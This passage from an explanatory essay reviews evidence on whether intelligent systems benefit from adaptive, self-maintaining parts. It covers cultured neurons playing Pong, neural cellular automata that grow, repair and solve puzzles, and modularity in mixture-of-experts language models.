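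He also proves that delegation is necessary for minimising free energy, the quantity at the centre of Friston's theory. The proof assumes that all viable futures are equally likely and then uses the same bound. It has the same gap, since slack at the lower levels is enough to satisfy the bound.

### Weak hypotheses against short ones

Bennett cites an experiment from *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023), in which a system that preferred weak policies outperformed one that preferred simple policies "by 110–500%".

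Several rules can explain the same examples, and a learner has to choose one to apply to new cases. The usual advice is to choose the shortest. Bennett proves that the weakest rule has the best chance of carrying over to a wider task if all tasks are equally likely. He acknowledges that another preference may do better on selected tasks, and it is hard to see why the tasks people care about would be spread evenly over all possible tasks.

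The experiment used strings of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer. There are 16 such strings for addition and 16 for multiplication. In each trial the program was given a sample of the strings for one operation, found both the weakest and the shortest rule that fitted, and used each rule to fill in a missing bit in all 16 strings. A rule succeeded only if it restored all 16 correctly. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each sample size.

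| Task | Strings seen, out of 16 | Success, weakest rule | Success, shortest rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% | 2 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% | 2.2 |

The "110–500%" figure is the ratios in the table's last column, written as percentages. The weakest rule succeeded 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest, or 10% to 400% more often, so "outperformed by" overstates the gap. The factor of 5 is the least reliable figure in the table because it depends on a success rate of 1%, which is two or three successes in at most 256 trials. A factor of two to three is a fairer summary for the larger samples.

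That is a real advantage, but on a very small problem. The experiment compared two ways of choosing a rule within a single layer, with no adaptation at a lower level. It supports Bennett's preference for weak rules but is not evidence for or against the claim that chips should learn.

### Neurons in a dish

Some direct evidence comes from living cells. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022) introduced DishBrain, which connects cultured neurons to the paddle-and-ball arcade game Pong. The cultures appeared to learn within five minutes, and control cultures did not. The title's claim of sentience goes well beyond what the game can support. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) then compared the cultures with reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program learns by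 trial and error from rewards.

Researchers grew about a million cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip with electrodes and connected the culture to a game of Pong. Electrical pulses at eight sites signalled the ball's position. The site gave the ball's height, and the frequency of the pulses gave its distance. Electrical activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular pulse at all eight sites. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of random stimulation and then a pause. One hypothesis is that the cells reorganise to avoid the unpredictable signal.

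A 20-minute session contained about 70 rallies on average, so the researchers gave each program 70 rallies too. They tested three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO), each with 150 separately trained networks. To check whether too much input was slowing the programs down, they tried three kinds of input: a 40 × 40 pixel image, four numbers giving the positions of the ball and paddle, and two numbers giving the position of the ball alone.

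With every kind of input, the cultures reached longer average rallies than any of the algorithms. Only the cultures' average rally length grew significantly between the first five minutes and the last fifteen. The algorithms overtook them only after tens of thousands of rallies.

The cultures clearly needed less practice than these programs did, but it is less clear how much this shows about living cells. The 150 networks all began with no experience, whereas 24 cultures supplied more than 250 game sessions, so in nearly every session the culture had played before, though Khajehnejad and colleagues leave open whether cultures retain what they learn over longer periods. The neurons also have ways of changing their connections that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years, and the networks had nothing comparable. The programs that received the shorter inputs had no hidden layers,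 which limited them to weighted sums of a few numbers. The researchers did not test newer algorithms designed to learn from less data, which they suggest for future work. Some of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that develops computing with living neurons.

They also tried a program based on active inference, an approach that grew out of the free energy principle, and found that it could learn faster, though it was sensitive to its settings. The program ran on an ordinary computer, so at least part of the gap comes from the learning method, and a better method can narrow the gap without any adaptation in the hardware.

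### Models that prove theorems

The most serious objection to the view that intelligence requires adaptation at the lower levels is that AI systems without it now do some of the hardest intellectual work. Developers train the leading models by gradient descent, which leaves everything beneath the weights fixed. In November 2026 a research system running one such model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that a computer has checked the proof and that human experts have understood it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

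These problems were unsolved, so nobody could have trained a model on the answers. Finding a proof by an unfamiliar route also fits James's definition well, since the goal is fixed and the means vary. If intelligence means success on difficult and unfamiliar problems, it doesn't depend on competent cells, self-repairing parts or adaptable chips.

Bennett's claim survives this because it is about efficiency. A model that proves a theorem after training on a large share of everything people have written may still have needed far more examples than a mathematician. But the comparison is hard, because a mathematician also inherits a brain shaped by evolution, and Pezzulo and Levin say that organisms inherit general strategies for learning. Choosing whether to count evolution as part of the training can change which system looks more efficient. Biology has a strong case on energy, which is easier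 to compare, though its low energy use might come from its materials and not from delegation.

Pezzulo and Levin could also reply that people supplied the problems. They propose rating systems separately on flexibility, on the ability to expand into new kinds of problem, and on autonomy. They accept that current AI can be very flexible within tasks that others set for it, but expect organisms to score higher on autonomy. That is reasonable, but a bacterium is autonomous without being intelligent in the everyday sense.

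The biological examples are most persuasive on robustness. A flatworm can lose its head in a poison it has never encountered and grow a new one that works. Computers instead achieve reliability by using error correction to keep variation in the parts from reaching the software, and by relying on people to replace whatever breaks. This works very well in a data centre but would work badly for a machine that had to maintain itself for years. Delegation looks most useful for that kind of machine, whose parts change or fail with nobody there to mend them.

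Bennett suggests testing the idea by varying which layers of a system are allowed to adapt, for example by letting the hardware learn along with the software, and measuring the effect on robustness and on the options that remain open. His paper does not run this experiment. A fair version would also give the adaptive and fixed systems the same energy and the same number of examples, and then damage both.

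## Many identical cells trained to grow and repair a pattern

The 1974 cell could repair its wall because its programmers had written a rule that kept spare links loose. Machine learning can find rules of this kind automatically. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells like the Game of Life, except that a small neural network determines how each cell changes. Every cell runs the same network, usually trained by gradient descent, and responds only to its nearest neighbours.

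Researchers had used evolutionary algorithms to find cellular automata that grow a chosen pattern. In 2004, for example, J. Miller evolved one that could grow a French flag from a single cell and regenerate it. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) replaced evolution with gradient descent, and most later work builds on its method. A regenerating flatworm inspired the model. Michael Levin, who argues that intelligent agents are made of competent parts, was a co-author.

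### What each cell does

The aim is to grow a small picture, such as a lizard emoji, from one cell. The picture is about 40 pixels wide and grows on a grid of 64 × 64 cells.

Each cell's state consists of 16 numbers. Three give its colour (red, green and blue), and a fourth, called alpha, marks whether the cell belongs to the pattern. Training determines what the other twelve carry, and they work rather like the chemical signals that real cells release.

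One step of the automaton has four parts:

1. **Perception.** Two fixed filters estimate how each of the 16 numbers changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Together with the cell's own state, this makes 3 × 16 = 48 numbers.
2. **Update.** The network turns the 48 numbers into 128 intermediate values, and those into 16 changes, which the program adds to the cell's state.
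3. **Random timing.** Each cell skips the update with a probability of one half. The grid therefore needs no central clock to keep the cells in step.
4. **Clearing empty cells.** A cell counts as living if it or one of its neighbours has an alpha above 0.1. The program sets every other cell to zero, so the pattern can spread only from its own edge.

Suppose one hidden number is 1 in the three squares to a cell's right and 0 in the other six. The horizontal filter gives those three squares weights of 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 4. The vertical filter gives them −1, 0 and 1, for a total of 0. The cell perceives these two totals, which show that the number increases towards the right. When the researchers rotated the two filters, the same network grew the picture at an angle without retraining.

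In symbols, the update for a cell with state s and perception p is

s ← s + m · f(p)

where f is the network and m is 0 or 1 at random. The network has 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 weights, and the constants it adds bring the total to about 8,300 parameters. That is tiny for a neural network, but it is more than the 6,400 numbers needed to store a 40 × 40 picture with colour and alpha. The method is therefore not a way to compress pictures. Its attraction is that the cells assemble the picture through local interactions alone.

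### Training through many steps

At the start of training, the weights in the network's last layer are zero, so the cells do nothing. The program places one seed cell in the middle of the grid, runs the automaton for a random number of steps between 64 and 96, and compares the result with the target. The loss is the squared difference in colour and alpha over all the pixels.

The program then calculates how each weight contributed to that loss using backpropagation through time, which works backwards from the final picture through every step. Because all the cells share one set of weights, the program adds up the effects that a small change in a weight would have had at every cell and every step. A weight might help to shape the lizard's tail at step 20 and spoil its head at step 60, and the sum reflects both.

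This is end-to-end training on one objective. The cells act locally while the pattern grows, and none has access to the target or the loss. A program that compares the whole picture with the target does all the learning.

### Growing, persisting and regenerating

Mordvintsev and colleagues first trained automata with a loss that measured only how well they matched the target after 64 to 96 steps. The cells grew the picture, but their behavior after that varied from one training run to the next. Some patterns died out, others kept growing, and a few happened to be almost stable.

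Running the automaton for thousands of steps in training would have fixed this, but it would have taken too much memory. The researchers instead kept a pool of 1,024 grids, all seeds at first. In each round the program took a batch from the pool, replaced the worst grid in it with a fresh seed, ran the automaton, updated the weights, and put the resulting grids back as starting points for later rounds. Over many rounds the automaton had to grow a picture from a seed, hold a finished picture steady, and improve a bad one.

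This training makes the target an attractor, a state that the system tends to return to from nearby states. Mordvintsev and colleagues removed half of a finished pattern, or cut a square from its middle, and found that one lizard pattern regrew well although it had not been trained to repair damage. Other automata trained with the same settings responded quite differently. The researchers warn that an automaton trained only to persist may react to damage by growing without control, not responding, or destroying itself.

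For the third kind of training, the researchers kept the pool and added damage. In each batch of eight grids, they replaced the worst with a seed and erased a random circle from each of the three best. The automata became much better at regrowing and also recovered from rectangular cuts, which were not part of the training.

All three versions used local rules and shared weights, but repair was dependable only when the training included damaged patterns. The evidence is mostly animations of individual automata, without recovery rates, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size. The result agrees with the 1974 model, which also needed something extra before it could repair itself.

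### Whether cells that correct errors speed up evolution

In *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence*, Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) used neural cellular automata to compare otherwise similar systems with and without adaptable parts, which Levin's animal examples did not do. They evolved grids of 8 × 8 cells to display a Czech flag after 25 steps, and varied how much the cells could do on their own.

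Each simulated organism has a two-part genome. The first part lists the starting states of the 64 cells, with four numbers per cell, or 256 in all. The second part holds the weights of the network that all the cells share, 164 or 192 numbers depending on the design. At each step, random noise disturbs each cell's state, and the network outputs a correction. The cell applies this correction with a fixed probability, called its competency level.

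At a probability of 0, the cells never act, so evolution can produce the flag only by encoding it directly in the starting states. At a probability of 1, every cell acts at every step. Hartl and colleagues kept the network's weights in the genome even when the cells could not use them, so that evolution always searched a space of the same size.

An evolutionary algorithm bred populations of 96 genomes for up to 2,000 generations and scored each genome by its average over eight noisy runs. An organism earned 64 points if all 64 cells ended up correct, and up to 6.25 more for keeping the flag intact throughout. The researchers counted the task as solved at a score of 64.

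In a pair of runs that they chose as typical, with moderate noise, evolution solved the task in 428 generations when the cells could act and 668 when they could not. The larger experiment used five noise levels and five probabilities, with 75 runs for each combination. (Noise of 1 would be as large as the biggest correction a cell can make in one step.)

| Noise per step | Probability of acting that evolved fastest | Cells that never act |
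|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 0 | solved quickly |
| 0.125 | 25% | solved, but more slowly |
| 0.25 | 50% | solved, but more slowly |
| 0.375 | 50% | no solution in 2,000 generations |
| 0.5 | 50% | no solution in 2,000 generations |

Passive cells did best without noise. Self-correction helped more as noise increased, but acting at every step was never the fastest option. Hartl and colleagues suspect this is because a new network starts out random, so cells that always act destroy even a perfect starting pattern.

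The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence about speed than it seems, because at a noise level of 0.5 evolution could not have found a solution without error correction, however long it ran. Uncorrected noise adds up, so over 25 steps each number typically drifts by 0.5 × √25 = 2.5, on a scale that runs only from −3 to 3. By a rough calculation, even a genome that started every cell as far as possible from the wrong colours would finish with about a dozen of the 64 cells wrong. The rows for 0.125 and 0.25 are better evidence about speed, because both kinds of organism can solve the task at those levels.

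Hartl and colleagues then let the probability that a cell acts evolve. Under heavy noise, most lineages ended with cells that nearly always acted, and without noise, most ended with cells that never did. A few lineages kept highly active cells although these weren't needed. One of these lineages could hold its flag for the full 25 steps at a noise level of 0.25, although its ancestors had evolved without noise.

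Cells that could act also made it easier to evolve a new pattern. When the researchers changed the target from the Czech flag to a related one, such as the Viennese flag, some populations with active cells adapted in about 20 generations, while evolving the Czech flag from scratch had taken well over 100.

This is the closest available test of the claim that systems do better when their lower levels adapt, and it supports a limited version of the claim. Error-correcting parts helped evolution when the parts were unreliable and when the goal changed, but they were a burden when the parts were reliable, as they are in digital computers. The cells did not learn during their lives, because evolution had fixed their network before an organism started to develop. The task was only to display a flag on 64 squares. On a slightly harder picture, a 9 × 9 smiley face, active cells beat passive ones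 only when each cell's network contained at least four parallel copies of its decision-making part.

### Cost and size

Mordvintsev and colleagues estimate that one cell needs about 10,000 multiplications and additions per update. Growing a single emoji on a 64 × 64 grid for 96 steps therefore takes up to about 4 billion operations, which a modern graphics processor or phone can do easily. An ordinary image file holds the same picture in a few kilobytes.

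Training is the harder part because backpropagation has to keep the intermediate values of every cell at every step. With 128 values per cell, a 64 × 64 grid over 96 steps produces about 50 million numbers per training example. *Neural Cellular Automata: From Cells to Pixels* (2025) notes that training time and memory grow with the square of the grid's width, and that information travels only one cell per update, so distant cells need more steps to affect one another. A grid four times as wide has 16 times as many cells and needs about four times as many steps, so it produces about 64 times as many numbers, or 3.2 billion per example. At four bytes each, they take up about 13 gigabytes.

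Larger filters or a global signal would speed up communication, but they run slowly on small devices or give up the local interaction that makes the method interesting. Several researchers have instead tried changing how the cells connect. *BraiNCA* (2026) replaces the grid with an arbitrary network, so a cell can connect to cells that are not next to it. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review with a software library, still describes the research as in its basic phase.

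### Reasoning puzzles

Growing a lizard pattern is far from intelligent work, so researchers have turned to puzzles. The usual test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy.

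The puzzles suit cellular automata because both use grids of coloured squares. In *ARC-NCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) trained a new automaton from scratch for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's two or three examples. They tested the method on the 262 puzzles in the public evaluation set whose grids keep the same size. A standard automaton solved 10.7% of them, and the best of four modified versions solved 12.9%. Two different automata can each make one of the two allowed attempts, and the best pair solved 15.3%. An enlarged version solved 16.1% on its own.

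The paper compares these scores with 10.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a leading general-purpose language model of early 2025, and puts the automata at about a thousandth of the cost. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4.5 took a different, private set of puzzles. Its cost of 29 cents per puzzle is also what a customer pays, whereas the automata's cost of less than a tenth of a cent counts only electricity. Better models also existed by then. OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, had scored 41% and 53% at ordinary settings on a semi-private set, and 87.5% with enormous computing resources.

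Xu and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, also trained automata by gradient descent on these puzzles and found the approach promising and efficient on a range of them. But because the automaton learns each puzzle from scratch, nothing it learns on one helps it with the next.

In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, removed that weakness by training one automaton on many puzzles at once and giving every cell a set of numbers that identified the puzzle. When shown the same new picture with different identifiers, the automaton carried out different transformations, such as filling the enclosed areas or the open ones. The best comparisons are with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) and LoopViT, which are also small, specialise in puzzles and repeat a step many times. They differ from the automaton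 mainly in having long-range connections, which let distant squares affect one another directly.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per puzzle | Solved in two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One automaton | 3.5 million | 2,400 trillion | 48.8% |
| Three automata together | 10.5 million | 7,100 trillion | 51.3% |
| TRM | 7 million | 3,800 trillion | 44.6% |
| LoopViT, small | 3.8 million | 80 trillion | 60.1% |
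| LoopViT, large | 17.6 million | 220 trillion | 65.8% |

The automaton beat TRM with half the parameters, but it scored 11 points below a LoopViT of about its own size and used 30 times as many operations. Much of that computation comes from running the automaton 3,264 times per puzzle and taking a vote, because its random updates lead to different answers. Etcheverry and colleagues say they wanted to know whether cells that respond only to their neighbours could reason at all, and were not trying to set a record.

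On mazes the automaton did much better than DeepThink, a network with 784,000 parameters. The researchers trained an automaton with 10,000 parameters on 9 × 9 mazes for three minutes, then enlarged the grid without changing any weights. It solved every 201 × 201 maze in the test, each about 500 times the area of a training maze. DeepThink solved 74% of them and used about 44 times as many operations. The automaton's activity spreads along all the paths at once, then a wave travels back from the dead ends and erases those paths. A local process suits a maze because the route at any point depends on the squares next to it. Training on a small grid also avoids the memory problem.

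Sudoku is a harder case for local cells, because a digit in one corner restricts squares across the board. On a set of extremely difficult boards, the automaton solved 92.7% with 512 parallel runs, while a recursive model with long-range connections solved 98.8% with 100 runs. The cells could escape from dead ends. On one board, they went from an almost valid solution to one with more conflicts before they reached the right answer.

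Etcheverry and colleagues trained most of these automata with a pool of earlier states and deliberate damage, as Mordvintsev and colleagues had done for repair. Automata trained without these methods did worse on puzzles harder or larger than those in training. Adding random noise to the cells' states during the test even improved the automata's accuracy. Practice at recovering from disturbed states therefore appears to help automata solve unfamiliar problems as well as repair damage.

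The researchers also tested repair directly. They let cells with high-confidence answers update half as often as the others. They then erased random circular patches 6,000 steps into a large maze. Activity concentrated on the damage and on the unsolved part of the maze. The grid repaired itself and finished the maze in slightly fewer steps, and with about half as many cell updates, as a grid whose cells all updated at the same rate.

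These results show that a system can solve fairly demanding puzzles without any part having access to the whole puzzle. But learning still relied on backpropagation through the whole grid. Etcheverry and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest looking for local learning rules.

### More than one scale, and more than one automaton

A basic neural cellular automaton has only one level, unlike an animal, which has cells, tissues and organs. The simplest way to add levels is to run several automata in sequence. *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes methods in which one automaton works on a coarse version of an image and others then work at higher and higher resolutions. This helps with large images because a signal needs fewer steps to cross a coarse grid. However, the levels are stages in a procedure, and the designers choose how many there are.

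Researchers have also set out to build hierarchies for their own sake. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) cites two examples, *Hierarchical neural cellular automata*, by Ritu Pande and Daniele Grattarola, and *Evolving Hierarchical Neural Cellular Automata* (2024), by Kameron Bielawski and colleagues. Hartl and colleagues used a fixed arrangement of levels in their flag experiments and hoped to add several layers of communication that cells could move between. Such a system would resemble an animal's organisation more closely than a sequence of image-processing stages does, but the experimenter would still supply the layers.

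Other versions use more than one rule. In *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025), a small network in each cell sets the probability that the cell follows each of several rules, so different regions can behave differently. The modified automata that Guichard, Reimers and colleagues used on ARC-AGI combine two rules, one that grows simple shapes and one that spreads signals about which shapes to use. This divides labour among the cells, as in real tissues.

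One unusual version has no target picture. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, presented it at an artificial life conference in 2025. In *Petri Dish NCA*, Zhang, Risi and Darlow put several neural cellular automata on one grid, each with its own network. Each automaton produces attack and defence values, which determine which automaton gains territory. Gradient descent keeps adjusting each network to help its automaton grow while the simulation runs, so there is no separate training phase. Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata* describes the aim as open-ended complexity, in which new behaviour keeps appearing without a designer specifying it.

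According to *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, a short summary by the AI education site DAIR.AI, the automata developed cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, where each type beats one rival and loses to another. Some also cooperated, although each network's objective was purely competitive. These reports don't show whether complexity keeps increasing. In 2026 Sakana AI released *Digital Ecosystems*, a version that runs in a web browser and lets users change the rules while the networks adapt.

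Petri Dish is closer to delegation than the other automata, because its networks change in response to what happens to them. Each automaton also has something at stake, since it can lose its territory. But it adapts as a whole, through weights that all its cells share, so a single cell cannot learn anything that the rest do not.

### What maintains itself

The trained lizard meets part of the definition of a self-maintaining unit, because its remaining cells restore it after damage, but the individual cells don't meet the definition. The loss measures only the picture, so training doesn't reward cells for maintaining themselves, and each cell is only a grid square that its neighbours can clear or fill. This is almost the opposite of the proposal for AI, which builds the whole from parts that already maintain themselves. The result is still useful to engineers because it suggests that a whole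 can repair itself even if its parts can't repair themselves.

The lizard is also not autopoietic. Nothing in the standard neural cellular automaton wears out as the links in the 1974 model do, so the cells have little to replace until someone damages the pattern. The constant noise in the flag experiments is closer to decay.

The update rule raises a more serious difficulty. Mordvintsev and colleagues compare the network to a genome that all the cells share. On this comparison, the network is an essential component that the system does not produce, like the catalyst in the 1974 cell. Unlike living cells, which copy and repair their own DNA, the lizard's cells cannot read, copy or repair their network. One could instead treat the network as the physics of the lizard's world, since every simulated organism, including the 1974 model, depends on rules that it does not make. But the genome comparison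 is more natural, because training adjusted the network's 8,300 numbers until they produced one particular lizard.

Mordvintsev and colleagues imagine building the grid in hardware from tiny separate computers, each with about 10 kilobytes of memory for the network and the control code. They suggest that such a machine could recover when several of its elements failed and restarted. It could regrow the picture after many cells lost their states, but a computer whose copy of the network became corrupted could not get a new one from the others, because neighbouring computers would exchange only their 16 state numbers.

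## What modules do in neural networks trained as one system

In a neural cellular automaton, every cell runs the same small network, so no cell can learn something the others do not. The networks behind today's language models, by contrast, have parts that differ from one another. Developers design some of these modules, while others form unplanned during training. Developers also run several complete language models as a team, so each model is a module of a larger system. These examples bear on the proposal's first claim, that the parts of an intelligent system should be bounded modules.

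### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this feed-forward network with many, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

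A router chooses the experts. It is usually just a table of weights, which the program multiplies by the hidden state x to get one score per expert, hᵢ. The program turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

gᵢ = e^(hᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(hⱼ)

It then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

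Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, and k is 2. Their probabilities are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Only the first two experts run, and the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale the two weights so that they add up to 1.

Sparse mixture-of-experts layers are attractive because they let a model have many more parameters than it uses at any moment. The model in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) has 14 billion parameters, but it runs only 8 of its 128 experts per layer on each token, so about 1 billion parameters are active. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on these layers, used up to thousands of experts and also described a two-level version, in which each expert is itself a mixture of experts with its own router.

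Training needs one more ingredient, because the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that rarely used experts then get too little gradient signal to improve, while the heavily used ones become bottlenecks. The standard remedy adds a load-balancing penalty to the loss:

L = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. If four experts share the tokens evenly, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If one expert gets every token with certainty, the penalty is 4. A newer method drops the penalty and adds an adjustable number to each expert's score before the top-k choice. The training program lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

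That method regulates workloads as a thermostat regulates temperature. An expert is a good example of a module, since its neurons connect densely to one another but exchange only a hidden state with the rest of the model. Unlike a living unit, however, it does nothing to stay in use. A cell that gets no nutrients dies, whereas an expert that gets no tokens stays in memory unchanged. If a fault corrupted its weights, no other expert would detect or repair the damage.

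### What the experts specialise in

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found no experts that specialized by subject, such as medicine or law, in an early open mixture-of-experts model. The router spread tokens over the experts in much the same way for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Some of the clearest regularities were superficial. For example, the spaces that indent computer code always went to the same experts.

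In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined three models and found that a small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing weight whatever the subject. These experts mainly handled syntax and the structure of reasoning, while the less used experts supplied knowledge of particular subjects.

In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee labelled individual experts by giving a language model the passages on which an expert had the most effect and asking it to describe the expert's function. Most had narrow functions. One expert completed the names of chemicals, another closed brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and a third responded to the administrative geography of Iran. To check the labels, the researchers wrote new sentences that should trigger a particular expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router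 did not choose that expert at all in 80% of cases.

Even a narrow description of what an expert does may be too tidy. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features would fall into one group if the expert covered a single subject, and into about 17 if they were a random assortment. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in the smaller OLMoE. An expert therefore covers mostly unrelated things, though not a completely random set.

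Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for why experts mix features. First, features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, if the program calculates the load-balancing penalty over a small batch of text on only a few subjects, the router has to spread those subjects across all the experts to keep the penalty low.

In a third account, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out that the router only multiplies and adds, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores and tend to use the same experts. Any specialisation therefore comes from how the whole network represents text rather than from the router. The specialisation is also hard to interpret. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than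 for entirely different questions.

The most detailed evidence suggests that neurons specialise by subject, but that this specialisation does not follow the boundaries between experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron contributed when six models processed mathematics, medicine, code and other kinds of text, then compared the top 6.25% of neurons for different samples. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, and two samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, where chance would give about 6%. The neurons that served only one subject were scattered unevenly over many experts, with 13–23% of the experts holding 66–83% of them.

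### Making the experts specialise

Developers can force the boundaries to line up. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained their model, EMO, so that all the tokens in a document had to use experts from one shared pool. They gave the model no subject labels, but documents on similar subjects came to use similar pools. They also had to calculate the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once, because with only a few, the penalty pushed tokens from the same document towards different experts and made training unstable.

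They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and deleted the rest. With a quarter of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on tests of knowledge, while an ordinary mixture of experts lost about 10. With an eighth, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. This helps anyone who wants to run part of a large model on a small computer. The complete EMO, however, scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the ordinary model on four of the five groups of general tests and 0.4 points above it on the other.

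*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports something similar on a smaller scale. Ordinary training, with or without load balancing, spread each task over many experts. Adding a term to the loss gave each task its own expert, but accuracy stayed about the same, with a slight gain when there were more experts.

Mixtures of experts are therefore good evidence that bounded parts save computation, but weak evidence that a clear division of labour makes a network more capable, since the standard models work well without one.

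### Learning the same sum twice

Smaller experiments can test the value of modules more directly, because the researchers know which parts an ideal solution would have. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) asked whether ordinary networks form such parts on their own. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask to remove as many weights as possible while the network still did one subtask well. The remaining weights showed which part of the network did that subtask.

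One network learned to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a signal. It specialised to some extent, using largely different weights for the two operations in its middle layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights there as addition.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether a network would reuse a module. The network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d. The researchers had it process the pairs one at a time, so one adding module would have been enough, but it learned addition twice. When they deleted the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, while the second sum was still correct 94% of the time. Networks of another type, which process their input over several steps, kept the two sums even more separate.

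Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to transform the data and carry it to the right place. Whether two tasks shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the tasks were. This is a serious limitation for a system meant to build new abilities from old parts. If a network learns addition separately for two sums, practice on one doesn't help with the other.

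### The gap between ideal and learned modules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, gave the networks modules and asked whether training would use them well. They invented data with known rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers and a label naming the rule, and rule c gives the answer

y = αᶜx₁ + βᶜx₂

where α and β are constants that differ from rule to rule. The ideal modular network would have one module for each rule.

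The researchers compared four designs. The first was a single large network with no modules. In the second, every module processed the example and the network learned how much weight to give each module's answer. The third also learned the weights, but based them only on the rule's label, so the numbers in the example could not affect them. In the fourth, the researchers matched each module to one rule by hand. They trained about 20,000 models, with 2 to 32 rules.

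The hand-matched networks performed best in most comparisons and learned faster, especially when there were many rules. The networks that had to learn the matching generally outperformed the single large network, but often only slightly. With few rules, the single network sometimes did better.

Learned matching went wrong in two ways. Some modules handled several rules while others did almost nothing, which Mittal and colleagues call collapse. One of their measures of it is

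C = 1 − R · (share of the work done by the least used module)

where R is the number of modules. With four modules, C is 0 if they share the work evenly and 0.8 if the least used one does 5% of it. The modules also divided single rules among themselves. Both problems grew worse as the number of rules increased.

Training did not find the ideal solution, although the learned networks could represent it. The researchers mention load balancing as a possible remedy, but it addresses only collapse. A network that assigns examples to modules at random avoids collapse entirely and still has no specialisation.

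*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports experiments on networks trained on functions that combine a separate component function for each of two inputs. A network with one block per input learned the component functions and gave correct answers for combinations of inputs outside its training data. A fully connected network did much worse on such combinations than on its training data. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes controlled tests in which a modular network needed the same number of examples however many inputs the task had, provided that its modules matched the task's structure. On most real problems, however, nobody knows that structure in advance.

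### Modules that form without a designer

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four areas that rely on different brain networks in humans: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most by comparing pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers.

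The most important neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% when the tasks were in the same area and by 3.0% when they were in different areas. Disrupting the neurons for one task reduced accuracy on the others by 25.9% on average within the same area and by 2.5% outside it.

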